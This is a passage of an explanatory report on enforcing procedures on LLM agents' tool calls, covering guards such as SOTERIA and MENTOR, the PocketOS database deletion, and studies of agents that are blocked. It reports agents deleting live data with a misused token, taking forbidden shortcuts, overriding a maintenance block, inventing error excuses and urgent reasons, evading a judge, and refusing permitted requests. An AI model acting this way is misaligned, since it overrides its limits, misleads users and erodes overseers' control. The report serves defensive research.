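Opus completed five fewer tasks and Haiku three fewer, while Gemini completed one more and GPT-5.4-mini the same number. Each model attempted each of the 43 tasks only once, so a difference of five could easily be chance. The pattern would also make sense if the restriction hurts stronger models more, because they can finish more tasks in their own way.

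The rules may have made some tasks harder or impossible. One rule forbids the agent to delete any spreadsheet, PDF or other common data file, even if the user asks it to. Others require extra steps around every file the agent writes. These steps aren't always wasteful. With SOTERIA, Gemini wrote 62 files, compared with 281 without it, read files about as often, and finished one more task.

Whether SOTERIA's safety gain justifies the tasks Opus lost depends on how much harm the violations did. The unguarded agent completed 13 tasks and broke at least one rule in 19 runs. If a finished task earns 1 point and each run with a violation loses *D* points, the unguarded agent scores 13 − 19*D* and SOTERIA scores 8. SOTERIA scores higher if *D* is more than 5/19, or about a quarter of the value of a finished task.

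A violation that deletes someone's data would easily do that much harm. But the most common violation on Toolathlon was writing a file without first looking at the folder or reading the result afterwards, which is usually harmless if the file is correct. If most of Opus's violations were like this, the average violation may have done less harm than losing a quarter of a task, in which case the unguarded agent would have been the better choice for these 43 tasks. A company could reduce the loss of capability by enforcing only the rules that prevent serious harm, such as those against destructive commands, and leaving the rest as advice in the plan.

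## MENTOR: computing the permitted next steps from a written manual

MENTOR is a program that works out from a written manual which tool calls an agent may make next. If the agent tries any other call, MENTOR blocks it and suggests a permitted one. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for routine office work, such as booking trips or ordering equipment, where staff already follow a manual. MENTOR checks each call as the agent makes it, so it doesn't need a plan in advance, unlike SOTERIA, which checks a whole plan before the agent starts work.

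### Telling the agent the procedure

A company could put the manual in the agent's instructions, which *Compile, Then Page* (2026) describes as the dominant practice. Without MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' agents still had the manual but followed it unreliably. GPT-5.4 mini completed 62% of one set of office tasks correctly in all five attempts, but only 21% of a set of retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 64% and 23%.

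Those are small models, but larger ones are inconsistent too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks with written policies. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 66.5% of tasks in an average attempt, but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of them. Not every failure was a broken rule, since the agent could also fail by changing the wrong record or missing a step.

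*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compares telling an agent the rules with enforcing them. It tests Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks from *SOPBench* (2025), where the agent should carry out some requests and refuse others.

| Version | Completed permitted requests | Stopped forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
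| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Program enforces the procedure | 90% | 98% |

Telling the agent the procedure prevented most violations, but it also made the agent refuse many customers it should have helped. This got worse as procedures grew longer. With ten or more conditions to check, the agent completed only 18% of permitted requests. On a cheaper Gemini model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden requests, while the program still stopped 98%. (Xiao and Liu work for Sponsio Labs, whose software the program grew out of.)

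### A ladder of customer remedies

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the shop's list of fallbacks. They work for Skilder, which sells a system for giving agents tools according to their role, and they tested a simulated version of that system.

In their scenario, a business customer has suffered an outage and wants a refund. The policy sets out the remedies in order:

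1. Check what the customer is entitled to and open a ticket.
2. Offer a 30-day extension.
3. If the customer declines, offer a 50% service credit.
4. If the customer declines that too, refund up to $500.

The customer turns down the extension and presses for money. Six models each had five conversations per version and could read the same policy in each. In two versions, a guard also blocked any refund attempted before the other steps.

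| Version | Refunded too early | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, policy to read | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Separate specialist agents, policy to read | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder, policy to read | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| All tools, with guard | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Skilder, with guard | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The guard eliminated early refunds with or without Skilder, so this result doesn't depend on the company's product. Without the guard, GPT-5.5 handled every conversation correctly. So did Claude Opus 4.7, except in the version with separate specialist agents, where it got three of five right. Telling a strong model the rules may therefore be enough when the policy is short, at least if one agent does all the work. But five conversations each is a weak test, because a model that skipped a step in one conversation out of ten would still pass all five 59% of the time.

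The guard blocked a refund in 20 conversations, and the agent then made a valid one in only 14 of them. Enforcing one rule also didn't prevent other mistakes. In another scenario, a customer demanded $1,200 when the agent's limit was $500, and the agent should have passed the case on without paying anything. With Skilder, no refund exceeded the limit in 60 conversations, but in nine of them the agent sent $500 that nobody had asked for.

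### Why blocked agents repeat themselves

When a guard blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result. If the message states only that the call didn't run, the model learns very little about what to do instead and often tries the same thing again. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 different actions.

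Anand and colleagues saw the same behavior when they tested other guards. One task asked for a business-class flight but gave no urgent reason, so the manual allowed only economy. *AgentSpec* blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting economy, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call, explained its refusals. But on an airline task it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user to confirm them first. Its input listed the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so it could not detect the loop.

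More informative refusals help modestly. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Across five models, the fuller refusal reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the number of blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly from 34 to 48. In *MetaPermit* (2026), agents still finished the user's task in 50% of blocked cases when the refusal explained the reason, compared with 32.5% when it didn't.

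Another approach is to guide the agent before it makes a mistake. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second model to track the agent's place in a workflow and send it the next step after each customer message. GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on 19% of telecom tasks by itself and on 61% with this guidance. With a guard that checked only calls that change data, the figure was 20%, because much of telecom troubleshooting is asking questions and running tests in the right order, which the guard doesn't check. Putting the same workflow in the agent's own instructions worked much less well than using a second model. On retail tasks, it lowered the score from 57.5% to 35%, while the second model raised it to 72.5%.

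### From manual to rules

MENTOR combines a guard with this kind of guidance, but a conventional program makes the decisions. Before the agent starts work, language models translate the manual into formal rules. One model writes the rules, and another invents example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program finds the examples where the rules and labels conflict, and the models revise the rules or the labels until the conflicts are gone or the rounds run out. A third model settles disputes by consulting the manual.

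For a simple travel manual, the rules for a trip from *x* to *y* look roughly like this:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Check the distance before booking | ¬*book*(*x*, *y*) W *checked*(*x*, *y*) |
| No flights under 500 km | G(*short*(*x*, *y*) → G ¬*fly*(*x*, *y*)) |
| Book the trip before finishing | F *booked*(*x*, *y*) |
| Business class only with an urgent reason and no economy seat | *class* = business → *urgent* ∧ *noEconomy*(*x*, *y*) |

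The first three formulas use linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. G means "always from now on", F means "at some point before the end", and ¬ means "not". *A* W *B* means that *A* must hold until *B* happens, or throughout if *B* never does. Each route has its own copy of the rules, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't allow the agent to book a trip to Montreal.

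The rule about business class instead restricts the inputs of a call. MENTOR gives such rules to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver can therefore both reject a forbidden input and find an allowed one.

### The game between agent and environment

MENTOR next turns the temporal rules into a game on a finite graph. The agent moves by choosing a tool call, and the environment moves by choosing the result. Each position records which requirements still apply, so the program doesn't have to reread the whole history. It then marks the calls available at each position:

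- An unsafe call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable.
- A progressing call helps to fulfil something the agent still has to do, such as making the booking.

Any other call is allowed but doesn't bring the task closer to completion.

Looking ahead matters because a call that breaks no rule when it is made can still cause trouble later. Suppose the shop's manual requires the agent to record a kettle's serial number before closing a case, and also forbids changes to the record after a refund. Refunding first breaks neither rule, but the agent could then never close the case properly. The game would mark the refund as unsafe until the agent has recorded the number.

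MENTOR allows only calls after which the agent can still comply with the manual, which is similar to keeping a system inside the recoverable region in Simplex. The guarantee is weaker than in Simplex because a compliant way to finish must exist, but reaching it may depend on a tool that fails.

### From Toronto to Chicago

A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and mentions no urgent reason. Before the agent's first call, a language model called the labeler converts the request into structured data: the route, the class and *urgent* = false. The run then goes as follows:

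| Agent's call | Result | MENTOR's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Book a train | Blocked | Check the distance first |
| Book a flight | Blocked | Check the distance first |
| Check the distance | 700 km | The trip still needs a booking |
| Book a business-class flight | Blocked | Book the same flight in economy |
| Book an economy flight | Confirmed | None |
| Finish | Allowed | None |

Each refusal includes the text of the relevant rule and a complete call that the agent could copy. The suggested call comes from the game for the distance check and from the solver for the economy flight. MENTOR would also have blocked an attempt to finish after the distance check, because the trip had no booking.

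Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected business class. MENTOR takes the reason only from the user's request, so a made-up one doesn't work.

MENTOR can give advice as text or directly change the probabilities of the model's next words. The direct method sets the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raises the probability of progressing ones. In the experiments, it added 0.5 to the probability of a progressing call, then 1.0 at the next step if the agent still hadn't made the call, and so on, each time rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that, after the distance check, the model would repeat the check with probability 0.8 and start a booking with probability 0.2. The boost raises the chance of a booking to 0.7/1.5, or 47%, and at the next step to 1.2/2.0, or 60%. The direct method requires access to the model's probabilities,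 which companies behind closed models generally don't provide in full.

### How this differs from a hand-written list

MENTOR restricts the agent starting with the first call, and nobody writes down the procedures it permits, so it isn't a fallback library in the strict sense.

| | Hand-written library | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| What people approve | Each procedure, its conditions and its end state | The manual |
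| Who checks the formal rules | People | Language models |
| What the agent may do | Follow an entry | Make any call that leaves a compliant way to finish |
| An action nobody anticipated | Blocked | Allowed unless it breaks a rule |

The agent has far more freedom under MENTOR than with a fallback library. If a manual requires five checks before a refund but doesn't specify their order, the agent can do them in any of 120 orders, while a library entry would normally set a single order. The agent can also make extra lookups that the manual never mentions.

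But people have vetted only the manual, and manuals leave things out. If the shop's manual doesn't mention gift cards, an agent under MENTOR could send a customer a $500 gift card, provided it has a tool for that, while an agent limited to the shop's three fallbacks could not. Runbooks written for people have similar gaps, and a company relies on its staff's common sense to fill them. A designer can instead deny every call that no rule explicitly permits, as Sankar and colleagues do in LeanGuard.

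A computed alternative also isn't always available. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes that would make blocked calls acceptable, and found one for 88 of the 252 calls whose only problem was a wrong input. For 64 of those 88, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search afterwards, so no agent received the corrected calls.

### Results

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and reported Pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score only 0.9⁵, or 59%. This strict measure suits work that a company repeats every day, where a procedure that fails one time in five isn't much use.

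These are some of the results with advice delivered as text:

| Agent | Tasks | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57 retail | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44 airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 operations | 64% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 retail | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 airline | 55% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 51 banking | 0% | 76% |
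| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 51 banking | 82% | 90% |

The operations tasks include jobs such as installing software on company computers. GPT-5.4 mini improved by seven tasks out of 47 on these, which could be luck, since each score has a standard error of six or seven points. But both commercial models improved on all four manuals that Anand and colleagues tried with them, which is unlikely to be chance.

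Without MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 72% of individual runs on the operations tasks, and its Pass^5 was 62%. If every task had been equally hard, its Pass^5 would have been about 19%. It must have got some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so most of its failures were probably consistent mistakes about the procedure rather than occasional slips. A guard that supplies the correct step is well suited to preventing such mistakes.

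Haiku did better on retail than its result suggests. Its success rate in individual runs rose from 29% to 41%, but many of the tasks it newly completed still failed in at least one of five runs.

Llama's rise from 0% to 76% is the largest, but it is an old, small model whose score could only improve. It also didn't always follow MENTOR's advice. In one medical task, the advice was to check the food inventory before treating a patient's low magnesium, but the model repeated its blocked call and the patient went untreated. When MENTOR acted directly on the model's word choices, the model checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese. Stronger models generally did better with the text advice.

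Qwen3.6 gained little from advice in some tests. On the operations tasks, it succeeded in 84% of individual runs with *AgentSpec* and 79% with MENTOR, so a model of that strength can often find the permitted alternative by itself. On the retail tasks, its Pass^5 was about 40% with MENTOR. The paper puts its score without MENTOR at 21% in the main results but 39% in a later comparison, so it is unclear whether MENTOR helped a lot or hardly at all.

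The operations, retail and airline tasks come from a benchmark by the same research group, described in *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote its tasks and grading checks from the manuals, and a solver compared the checks with a separate formal model of each manual. This comparison catches many errors, but if language models misread an ambiguous rule in the same way for both the benchmark and MENTOR, an agent would earn credit for following the misreading.

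### When the translation is wrong

MENTOR enforces its formal rules, but nobody has proved that they match the manual. Agreement with the example runs is some evidence that they do, but a language model wrote those runs as well as the rules. Results also depended heavily on which model translated the manual. The small model Qwen3 got 64% of the operations tasks right in all three attempts with rules by Claude Opus 5, compared with 34% with rules by Qwen3.8. A company can reduce the risk of a mismatch by having someone read the rules, much as He and colleagues did for SOTERIA, though Anand and colleagues note that even experts find temporal logic difficult.

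Labeling errors can also make correct rules fail. The labeler interprets free-text tool results as well as the user's request. If it recorded 700 km as "under 500 km", MENTOR would forbid every flight to Chicago for the rest of the task. On the medical tasks, Qwen3 succeeded three times out of three on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labeling, but on only 2% to 7% when the labeler was one of several open models without extra training. Without MENTOR, Qwen3 had succeeded five times out of five on 33%, so a bad labeler was much worse than no guard. A small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. Labeling with GPT-4.1 cost at most about a cent per task.

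MENTOR doesn't check what the agent writes to people. The shop's agent could follow every rule about refunds and still promise a customer money they won't receive. For this reason, Anand and colleagues don't consider MENTOR suitable for conversations. They also adapted the retail and airline tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with SOTERIA's. This gap matters for any guard on tool calls. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30% of guarded customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41% without a guard. PolicyGuide reads the conversation, but its judge is a language model, and an agent can get past it by immediately repeating a blocked call.

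The rule that an agent must finish its work can also keep it running when it can't finish. If the booking service is down, for example, a failed attempt doesn't remove the duty to book the trip. MENTOR then doesn't let the agent stop until it reaches a preset limit, which was 25 calls on the operations, medical, retail and airline tasks. To avoid this, the manual has to state that handing the case to a person also counts as finishing.

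## What language-model agents do when no approved option fits

When no approved option fits, an agent should hand its task to a person, but some agents take a forbidden route and others invent a reason why they can't help. SOTERIA's default mode sends the agent back to its own reasoning at this point, though a monitor still checks every call. No such monitor stopped the coding agent that deleted a startup's database in April 2026.

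### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, blames both the coding tool and the company that stored the data. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. Crane gives this sequence:

1. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
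2. It ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions.
4. A single call deleted the volume, which held the live database. Railway's software didn't ask for confirmation.

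Railway's backups of the volume seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this before anyone knew the outcome, and accounts based only on that post make the loss sound permanent. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, though the article wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway had kept separate disaster backups, so the harm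 was a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane claims in a post that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

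When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its earlier action, but this one fits the sequence of events.

### Would a library have helped?

A credential mismatch is an ordinary failure, so even a short library would probably cover it. One entry could have the agent stop and ask a developer for the right credential. Another could have it rebuild the staging environment from a script, but only after a program confirms that the live system isn't using the same volume, a check that would have prevented the deletion.

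If the library had existed only as text in the agent's instructions, though, the agent might have ignored it. The agent already had written safety rules. The one it quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them, but it didn't mention storage volumes. A list of permitted actions is safer because nobody has to think of every dangerous action in advance, but an agent can still ignore the list unless something enforces it.

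A monitor on the agent's named tools might also have missed the deletion, because the agent used a general-purpose command to contact Railway directly. The most reliable place to stop the deletion was at Railway, where a token limited to web domains would have made the call fail whatever the agent decided.

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the owner changed their mind, but deletion calls from other programs skipped this delay. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's help forum, describes an earlier loss on 13 April, when a customer trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes deleted the wrong one with the same kind of call. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to these calls only after the PocketOS incident.

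### When the official route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents overstep their limits when they get stuck. It used seven simulated workplace tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget is short. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Ten models ran every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all, and a program checked the system's final state to see whether the agent had used the shortcut.

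These are the results for seven of the conditions:

| Shortcut | Official route | Other change | Shortcuts taken, of 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Open | None | 4 |
| Forbidden | Open | Monitoring | 6 |
| Forbidden | Open | Critical stakes | 4 |
| Rules are vague | Open | None | 14 |
| Permitted | Open | None | 17 |
| Permitted | Open | Shortcut is no use for the task | 1 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | None | 37 |

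Blocking the official route raised the share of runs in which agents broke the rules from 1.9% to 17.6%. Calling the task critical made no difference. In the other blocked runs, agents stayed within the rules, which usually meant leaving the task unfinished.

The models differed greatly in how often they took the shortcut. Across all eight conditions, Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of runs combined, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never did. These rates slightly overstate misbehavior, because the rules permitted 18 of the 86 shortcuts. In one blocked budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, took the credits from another team without the required approval and noted that the finance department could sort it out later.

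Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score here is limited reassurance, because the same model deleted PocketOS's database. The model took no shortcuts, but only 21 of its runs had a blocked route, so its true shortcut rate could be as high as 16%. The two cases may also involve different kinds of mistake. A model that respects every boundary it recognizes can still do damage if it misjudges which system it is working on. The benchmark's policy documents marked the boundary, whereas the PocketOS agent apparently believed that it was deleting test data.

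Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent deliberately took a shortcut to get the task done. In 74 of them, the agent had first tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. More documentation would probably not have helped much in those cases.

An approved way to report the problem might have helped. In a follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route and ran the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common.

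| Version | Shortcuts taken, of 18 runs |
|---|---|
| No change | 13 |
| Prompt reminds the agent to report obstacles | 4 |
| Prompt states the specific boundary | 4 |
| Agent can file an approved report that it is stuck | 4 |

With so few runs, the true rate of shortcuts could be from 49% to 88% without a change and from 9% to 45% with one. The three changes reduced shortcuts equally, but with the approved report, 14 of the 18 runs also ended in a valid report that somebody could act on, while the two prompts mostly left the task unfinished.

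The option to report didn't stop every shortcut. In one run, the agent overrode a maintenance block, completed the job and then filed a report that it had been blocked. Systems still have to enforce their restrictions, because the option to report only makes agents less likely to try to bypass them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behavior outside this benchmark, including cases where Claude worked around restrictions on data, and reports minimal real-world impact.

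### Invented excuses

A stuck agent can also mislead people about why it is stuck. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) starts from an incident in a test of a banking agent at J.P. Morgan. When a user threatened to end the connection, the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, replied three times with a realistic error message, though no error had occurred. Once the user went back to the normal login procedure, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

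In one experiment, a program forbade the one thing a customer wanted, such as seeing a bill. A second language model played the increasingly frustrated customer. The agent's instructions came in nine levels, numbered 0 to 8. Levels 4 to 7 each removed another kind of honest reply, until at level 7 no honest reply could satisfy all the rules.

| Level | Honest replies removed so far | Turns with an invented excuse |
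|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | None | 0 of 360 |
| 4 | Sharing the data anyway | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | Also admitting to being an AI | 22 of 300 |
| 6 | Also citing company policy | 4 of 30 |
| 7 | Also taking back an earlier claim | 100 of 300 |

The agent invented something in six of the eight 60-turn sessions at levels 5 and 7. In one session, it told the customer that a transfer between the customer records system and the billing module was running late, though its instructions mentioned only a screen with a loading symbol. It also invented error codes, but these were less spontaneous because the level 7 prompt contained cut-off error messages, which the agent completed.

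These rates can't be applied to ordinary deployments. GPT-4o, the only model in the study, is old, and the prompts encouraged fabrication. Level 2 allowed plausible explanations, and level 3 hinted at the kind of excuse to use. The agent fabricated nothing at level 3, where it could still reply honestly, so the hints alone weren't enough. But no version removed the honest replies without also including the hints, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The counts also depend on what qualifies as fabrication. Rodríguez and colleagues describe the agent citing nonexistent "audit restrictions" at level 4 but record no fabrication there.

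The most useful result for a designer may come from a repeat of the experiment with agents in five departments of the bank. At level 5, all of them made things up except the compliance officer, whose formal role let it truthfully tell customers that it wasn't authorized to comment.

Fabrication also seems easier to prevent than to stop. When Rodríguez and colleagues supplied the correct account data before the agent had invented anything, the agent passed it on. When they supplied it after three turns of invented excuses, the agent ignored it and kept inventing. There were only six such trials, each under different conditions, but they suggest an agent should hand over as soon as it gets stuck.

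### A truthful handover entry

A fallback library therefore needs one entry that is always permitted, in which the agent stops, explains honestly that it can't continue and passes the task to a person. In the first section's notation, this entry, *h*, must belong to *E*(*s*) in every state *s*, so the set of permitted entries is never empty. Baheri and Wei's filter has this property, but SOTERIA's airline rules don't.

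The agent's other rules have to allow the handover. If the shop tells its agent to resolve every request, never mention internal systems and never refer customers elsewhere, then when a kettle refund fails, the agent can't answer honestly without breaking a rule. The shop can remove the conflict by making an exception for handovers. The handover also shouldn't depend on the tool that has just failed, and whoever scores or trains the agent should count an honest handover as an acceptable result.

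The agent must also be honest about what it doesn't know. If the payment service timed out, "your refund failed" may be false. A better message would be "I can't confirm your refund. A colleague will check it and reply by tomorrow." The shop must then have a colleague who checks.

Rodríguez and colleagues worry that honest refusals could help attackers work out an agent's hidden rules. The message above reveals very little about those rules, so a short handover can be truthful without explaining every restriction. They also suggest that software could check before each reply whether the agent's rules can all be satisfied, and hand over if they can't. Nobody has tested this, but it should be feasible for rules about tool calls and much harder for an instruction such as "be helpful".

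### Estimating the coverage gap

How often an agent needs this entry depends on the coverage gap. A developer can count the logged failures for which no entry works, but the log can't directly show failures that haven't happened yet. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

*P*(new) ≈ *N*₁/*N*

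Here *N* is the number of logged failures and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 60 kinds appear only once among 400 failures, the chance is about 60/400, or 15%.

To see why, imagine picking one of the 400 logged failures at random. The chance that its kind appears nowhere else in the log is 60/400, or 15%, because 60 of the failures were of a kind that appeared only once. If the order of failures doesn't matter, the most recent failure also had about a 15% chance of being new when it occurred. The chance for the next failure will be almost the same.

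If 30 other kinds appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 20% for the estimate.

Coverage is the share of failures for which some entry works, whether or not the kind of failure is known. If 85% of the shop's failures are of known kinds, and its entries work for 90% of those and none of the new ones, coverage is 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%. Counting only the failures in the log would give 90%. If a broad, symptom-based entry such as "put the refund on hold" also works for a third of the new kinds, coverage rises to 81.5%. The always-permitted handover shouldn't count, because it would bring every library's coverage to 100%.

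The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Failures are independent. Suppose that 200 of the 400 records come from a single outage, of a kind that never occurred at any other time. Counting the outage once leaves 201 failures and 61 kinds that appear once, and the estimate doubles to 30%.
- The log is complete. If a tool returns a plausible wrong value and nobody notices, the failure never enters the log.
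- The developer sorts failures consistently. Treating every error message as its own kind inflates the estimate, and putting all payment errors together lowers it. A sensible rule is to put two failures in the same group if the same entry would handle both.
- Future failures come from the same mix as past ones.

The last assumption stops holding whenever the tools or tasks change. Suppose the shop switches to a new payment company, payments account for 30% of failures, and the new company's errors are all unfamiliar. The chance that the next failure is new is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 40.5%, even though the estimate from the log is still 15%. A new language model can have the same effect, since it may make different mistakes. Developers should restart the count for any part of the system that has changed.

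The estimate also gives every failure the same weight, so the shop can't use it to predict whether the next surprise will be a misspelled address or a deleted database. Sharing logs would help with rare, serious failures. The PocketOS deletion may have been the first of its kind at PocketOS, but Railway had seen another customer lose a volume in much the same way 11 days earlier.

### How much improvisation to allow

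At 20 failures a day, the shop's agent would meet about three new kinds. Handing all of them to people is safe only if those people have time to deal with them, and Waymo's remote staff did not during San Francisco's blackout. Some failures also get worse during the wait, or need a remedy that isn't on the list, as OpenAI's 2024 outage did.

The case for improvisation also gets stronger as models improve. In the first section's example, the library finished 665 of 1,000 failed runs and was the better choice if one damaging run was worse than losing 18.5 finished tasks. If a stronger model finished 950 by improvising and did damage in only 5, that threshold would rise to (950 − 665)/5 = 57 tasks, and the library might no longer be worth keeping.

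However, companies tend to give stronger models more powerful tools, which makes each mistake more harmful. Mistakes can also compound. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may act further on its first wrong decision and make the situation worse. Abdelwahab makes the same point about agents on Railway, which tend to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. An agent that improvises is most exposed to this risk because nobody prepared it for the situation it is in.

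One compromise is to let the agent improvise only when someone can undo the result. Railway's approach is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". If the shop could fully reverse nine of the ten damaging runs in the original example, the break-even point would rise from 18.5 finished tasks to 185, and improvisation would be better for most everyday work.

An undo period helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been enough, but a wrong price in the shop's catalog might go unnoticed for weeks. Undoing an action also doesn't undo its consequences, such as an email that a customer has already read or a Saturday morning without bookings. The agent shouldn't decide what is reversible, since the PocketOS agent apparently thought it was deleting something harmless. The developer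 has to decide beforehand which tools' actions can be undone, and keep the agent from shortening the undo period or emptying the trash.

The agent could also improvise in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes don't matter, and then submit its solution for approval. Railway offers something similar, collecting changes to a project into a list that a person can inspect before any of them takes effect. Checking a specific proposal should take people less time than solving the problem themselves, though they can still become overloaded. The sandbox must also be fully separate from the live system. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment but could reach a token that worked on the live system.

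Crane's proposals are closer to these compromises than to a strict library. They include tokens with narrower permissions, backups stored elsewhere and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. All of them limit the damage an agent can do without prescribing how it should solve a problem. Crane told Leib that the incident hadn't changed the plan to use AI every day.

Permissions like these can't prevent every harmful choice within the agent's normal powers. An agent allowed to issue refunds can still issue the wrong ones. Approved entries remain the safer option for actions like this, which are part of the job and hard to reverse. People can add to the library as they review what happened in each handover or sandbox trial.

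Developers can use the failure log to help decide which entries to write first. With 60 kinds of failure seen once and 30 seen twice, an extension of the Good–Turing estimate gives each of the 60 about a 1 in 400 chance of being the next failure. At 20 failures a day, an entry for one of them would be used about once every three weeks. A kind that has already occurred 20 times would come up about once a day, so its entry should normally be written first. But a vetted entry for a rare failure that could destroy something irreplaceable may be worth writing even if the agent never uses it.
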